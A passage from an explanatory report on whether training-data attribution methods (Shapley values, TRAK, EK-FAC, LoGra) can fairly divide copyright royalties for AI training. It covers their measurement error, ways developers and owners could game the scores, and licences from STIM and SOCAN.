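Later research has mostly changed who shares the value and how they divide it. *AME* (2026) includes the owners of the base model, the people who fine-tune it and those who supply training images. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) deals with owners who split themselves up to collect more. Suppose two owners have interchangeable catalogues and each gets half the royalty. If one divides its catalogue between two companies, and each part is still good enough on its own, the rule counts three equal participants and the owner who split collects two-thirds. *Faithful Group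 Shapley Value* tested this kind of splitting with logos from four brands, using 30 images for each, and then split Google's and Sprite's images into groups of 20 and 10. The shares calculated with Wang and colleagues' method changed even though every brand still had the same images. The new rule reduced this effect.

### Two near-identical works

The choice between leave-one-out and Shapley scores matters most when works overlap. Suppose two encyclopaedias have almost the same article on the French Revolution, and a model trained on either can give answers worth $100 to its developer. Removing one article changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out score of zero, even though removing both would cost the developer $100. A Shapley score averages what an article adds over both orders in which the two could be added. Whichever comes first adds $100 and the other adds nothing, so each scores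 $50. Wang and colleagues use this kind of overlap to argue that leave-one-out could deny any royalty to owners whose material a model depends on.

Neither the leave-one-out score of zero nor the Shapley value of $50 is what a willing buyer would pay. Suppose that the developer could commission a replacement article for $30, and that each encyclopaedia would lose readers worth $5 by licensing. If the encyclopaedias compete, the price falls towards $5, because the developer needs only one of them. If one company owns both, it can charge up to $30. Both prices lie between the two measures. Neither measure accounts for the replacement, which is not in the training data, or for the readers the owners would lose.

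In practice the scores measure changes in a model's error, not dollar values, and a small change in error can be worth a great deal to a developer or nothing. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) makes a similar point that Shapley and influence scores depend on a chosen measure of performance, and that there is no agreed way to convert that measure into money.

This objection is weaker when a rate setter has already fixed the size of the pool, because the scores then only have to divide it in the right proportions. But the Copyright Royalty Board divides cable royalties by relative marketplace value, and a tribunal using the same standard would still have to ask whether Shapley scores divide the pool roughly as a market would.

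### How accurate the estimates are

Yu and colleagues built a test with a known answer. They took Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with about four billion parameters, and taught it invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value. Only their documents contained these facts, so a good method should rank those documents above all others.

The attribution method TRAK found about 90 per cent of the relevant documents when one document taught each fact, but fewer than 10 per cent when 50 did. The rate for EK-FAC, another method, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. The second case is more realistic, because most facts worth knowing appear in many places on the web. Adding documents that imitated the wording of the test questions but had nothing to do with the facts cut TRAK's success rate to almost zero. BM25, an old search-engine formula that only matches words, did well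 throughout, although the facts involved invented names, which are easy to match.

The evidence in a document usually lay in a few words, and the standard methods diluted it by averaging over the whole text. They also gave little weight to words the model had learned well. The usual error measure multiplies a word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word, so a word predicted with 99 per cent confidence has its gradient reduced to a hundredth. Removing this factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring words raised the success rate by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

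The first change also helped in a test with real facts. Yu and colleagues removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy fell. It fell by 8 per cent with the usual TRAK scores and by 40 per cent with the corrected scores. Attribution is therefore improving quickly, but the tests involved one-word answers, and Yu and colleagues still advise caution in uses such as copyright.

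Calculating a royalty also requires scores to be the right size, not just in the right order. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open music generator on the catalogues of 22 artists. They then retrained it 22 times, leaving out one catalogue each time, and compared the effect on 200 generated pieces with the estimates from EK-FAC and a variant of TRAK.

EK-FAC and the TRAK variant ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about a thousand. A uniform difference in scale would cancel out when a fund divides a fixed pool, but errors of direction would not. For 6 of the 22 artists, EK-FAC's scores tended to fall as the true contribution rose, and the TRAK variant's did the same for 3. In a second experiment, with 100 artists' melodies and harmonies, LoGra did better than TRAK, but both were again far too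 noisy.

Zhang and colleagues turn this noise into a pay rule. An artist receives a fixed fee plus a royalty on the revenue that attribution credits to the catalogue, and the royalty rate is

I / α

The quantity I measures how well the scores track true contributions, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). α measures how much the artist dislikes unpredictable income. If α is 2 and I is 0.05, the artist would get a royalty of 2.5 per cent and most of the pay as a fixed fee. At most 1 of the 22 artists had scores precise enough for a royalty to beat a fixed fee. Closing half the gap to perfect attribution would take a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times as high.

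The formula favors royalties by design, which makes these results more striking. Zhang and colleagues also show that a platform interested only in profit would pay a fixed fee even with perfect attribution, because under royalties it would have to compensate artists for bearing risk. Royalties are better only if someone also values matching pay to contribution.

Both experiments add material to an existing model, which is much easier to study than a commercial model's initial training on trillions of words. *Under the Influence* (November 2026) describes itself as the first systematic evaluation of influence functions for initial training. It criticises previous studies for not checking whether the highest-scoring texts had the properties relevant to the model's behaviour.

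### A hundred dollars a work

If a fund collects $1 billion a year for 10 million works, the average payment is $100. A leave-one-out test estimates a work's contribution by comparing a model trained with the work to one trained without it. Suppose that chance differences between training runs change a model's measured value by 0.1 per cent (an invented figure). Applied to the whole fund, that is an error of $1 million for one run and about $1.4 million for the difference between two runs. The test would then estimate a $100 payment with a typical error of $1.4 million. Reducing the error to $100 by averaging would take 200 million pairs of runs.

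Scores computed during training avoid the retraining. If they added a tenth to the cost of a $100 million run, they would cost only $1 a work across 10 million works. Dealing with owners who doubt the result would cost more. Each hour that a $1,000-an-hour expert spends on a complaint costs as much as ten average payments of $100. Most works would also earn less than the average, because much of the money would go to a few large and frequently used works.

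### What an opposing lawyer would ask

The Copyright Royalty Board accepts imprecise evidence, as it did when it estimated sport's share of the cable fund. But that estimate concerned one large category, and several economists had examined it. American federal judges deciding whether to admit an expert's method consider whether anyone has tested it and what its error rate is. An expert estimating what a single blog post contributed to a commercial model would have no error rate to give.

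The choice of test prompts would be easy to dispute. Suppose a medical publisher earns 60 per cent of the royalty on medical questions and 5 per cent on everything else. Its overall share is 10.5 per cent if a tenth of the prompts are medical and 21.5 per cent if three-tenths are. On a $1 billion pool, the difference is $110 million. A random sample of customers' actual questions would answer most of this objection, but in-training scores require the prompts before the model has any customers.

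A lawyer could also ask for the calculation to be repeated with a different random seed, the number that sets the model's starting point and the order of the texts. Retraining methods would produce a different result each time. In-training scores describe the actual model, so each work has only one score, but that score depends partly on chance. When two similar articles appear at different points in training, the later one may earn less because the model has already learned most of what it contains.

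Owners could not check any of these calculations without the developer's model and training data. A tribunal could order the developer to give them to a neutral expert. That expert would still have to pick a method, and both sides would know that the methods disagree, sometimes on whether an artist's contribution was positive or negative. This would be harder to settle than the dispute between Marx and Watt over song royalties, where the judges could at least read the assumptions of both models.

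### Gaming the scores

Developers can lower attribution scores without changing the attribution method. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, trained a tiny language model on 20 popular old books and pretended that authors had to be paid for 15 of them. For each of 1,000 points in the generated text, the 1,000 training examples with the highest scores shared the payment equally. The developer then trained the model further on the paid books and, in some versions, also made it partly forget the free ones. The developer could not see the scores or alter the attribution method.

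| What the developer did | Authors' share of $1 (TRAK) | Authors' share of $1 (LoGra) | Next character predicted correctly | Text matched to the right book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Extra training on paid books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| Extra training, slight forgetting of free books | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Extra training, strong forgetting of free books | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% | 82.1% |

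The last column reports how often another AI model correctly identified which book the text resembled. Extra training strengthened the books' influence on style but cut the authors' pay, because texts with large gradients score higher and a text's gradient is smaller when the model has learned it well than when it has forgotten it. In a separate demonstration on two film and play scripts, George Lucas's share of the payment for a passage about Luke Skywalker fell from 45 cents to 10 cents.

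The largest cut in payments would not be worthwhile for a real developer, because the model also became much worse at predicting the authors' text. Extra training alone lowered its accuracy too, and Keating and colleagues suspect that this was because the model had overfitted, or learned the particular books too exactly. The model has only about 11 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial one, and LoGra resisted the attack much better than TRAK. Still, the milder versions of the attack use steps that developers take anyway, so a tribunal would find it hard to establish that a developer had meant to cut payments.

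Yu and colleagues' correction may help here because it removes the factor that gives less weight to well-learned words, but Keating and colleagues tested only the existing scores.

Owners can also game the scores. In Yu and colleagues' test, TRAK failed on documents that copied the form of a question without answering it, and anyone could publish thousands of these. Keating and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who supplied data earned more by making their examples hard for the model to learn. Owners could game Wang and colleagues' rule by submitting several copies of the same work.

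A fund can remove exact copies and require owners to prove their identity, but it may not be able to tell works written to score well on influence from honest ones. Many people already write web pages to rank well in search results, and paying for influence would give them a reason to write for the influence score too.

### The Swedish licence

STIM, the Swedish society that collects royalties for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, included attribution in a licence in September 2025. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets people generate songs, as Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews. Because the licence is voluntary, it shows how attribution works in practice but not what effect attribution would have under a compulsory scheme.

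The first version of STIM's licence covers only works whose owners agreed when STIM asked them individually, starting with recordings from its subscription subsidiary, Cora Music. A developer may train one version of a model and needs a new licence to retrain it. According to STIM's *License for AI services*, the developer must also use an approved attribution provider to report which works influenced the generated music and how much.

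STIM splits the payment for training equally among all the works in the licence. It plans to divide the payment for generated music according to attribution, but where attribution is unreliable it will base the split on how the works were used in the training data. STIM calls attribution technology "relatively new and untested", and for now it requires monthly reports mainly to learn from them.

STIM's preferred provider is Sureel. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* explains that a developer has to build Sureel's system into training. During training, the system learns a set of figures for each work, which later help to estimate the work's percentage influence on a new song. The system therefore cannot help owners whose music is already in models trained without it, such as those of the music generators Suno and Udio. When the article appeared, nobody had published an example of a payment.

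The licence requires a neutral third party, according to *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* by CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies. In June 2026 Warner Music Group (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Sureel, the company that measures each owner's share, and would run it as a standalone platform. Warner owns one of the three largest record companies and more than a million song copyrights. If the licence grows to cover Warner's music, Sureel will be measuring its own parent company's share. STIM can approve other providers, and a rate setter that relied on attribution would need a rule about who may own them.

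Canada's society, SOCAN, approved another provider, Musical AI, in July 2026. Creators must opt in, and the system estimates how much each recording or composition influenced a generated track, according to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026).

### Attributing to groups of works

Attribution is much more reliable for large groups of works. In the $1 billion fund example, a group of 100,000 works would earn $10 million on average. An error of $1.4 million is 14 per cent of that, and averaging four pairs of runs reduces it to 7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used whole catalogues for a similar reason, and because a catalogue usually has one owner to pay.

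A rate setter could use attribution to divide the pool among classes of work and a simple rule to divide each class's share. It could train a small model four times on each of the 32 combinations of five classes. At $100,000 a run, the 128 runs would cost $12.8 million, about 1.3 per cent of one year's pool. The results could also show how much the classes overlap, which a word count can't.

A small model may not learn from books or code in the same proportions as a large one, so the developer would have to show that each class's share stays roughly stable as the model grows. Someone must also decide which works belong in each class. Textbooks could count as books or as educational material, and publishers would argue for whichever class had the higher score per work. The rate setter could limit these disputes by fixing the classes before anyone saw results.

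Good and bad writers in the same group would earn the same amount for the same number of words. Zhang and colleagues argue that uniform contracts drive away the most distinctive artists, whose loss does the most harm. Under a compulsory licence, these artists could not withdraw existing works, but they might publish less or put new work behind a paywall.

### Paying without attribution

A fund could skip attribution and divide the money by registered works, length or use. Based on the figures above, this would suit small owners, whose payments are smaller than any plausible attribution error. Developers would have no reason to manipulate attribution scores, although owners could still split works or register worthless ones. The 30 per cent licence for AI music services in GEMA's *Two components* also has a minimum linked to the amount of music a service generates, so the price does not depend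 on the influence of any single song.

Supporters of attribution can answer that simple rules are also wrong. Splitting money equally among songs pays a song that shaped thousands of generated tracks the same as one that shaped none. STIM believes that owners should earn in proportion to what their works contribute, and the law firm Venable (2026) argues that attribution only needs to be "fit-for-purpose", not certain. That standard is reasonable for a voluntary music licence with a few hundred owners who can leave, but it is harder to meet under a compulsory licence, where an owner who disagrees with a score cannot leave.

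A fund that did not pay according to scores could still use them, for example to flag works for a person to check before the fund pays. Wang, Mittal and their co-authors found low-quality texts in a training collection, which suggests this use.

Attribution is also easier when a chatbot looks up works to answer a question, because the software can record which ones it retrieved. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) proposes a way to divide the value of such an answer. For every group of creators, it compares the value the group could have produced on its own with what the group would be paid, and it chooses the payments that make the largest shortfall as small as possible. If an answer needs article A and either B or C, this method gives the whole value to A, as competition between B and C would. The Shapley value would also pay B and C.

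If a chatbot looks up five articles to answer a question, a developer could test all 32 combinations by asking the question again with some of the articles missing. This would cost perhaps a few cents and require no retraining. But it measures the value of looking up an article, which Open Future's proposed training royalty does not cover.
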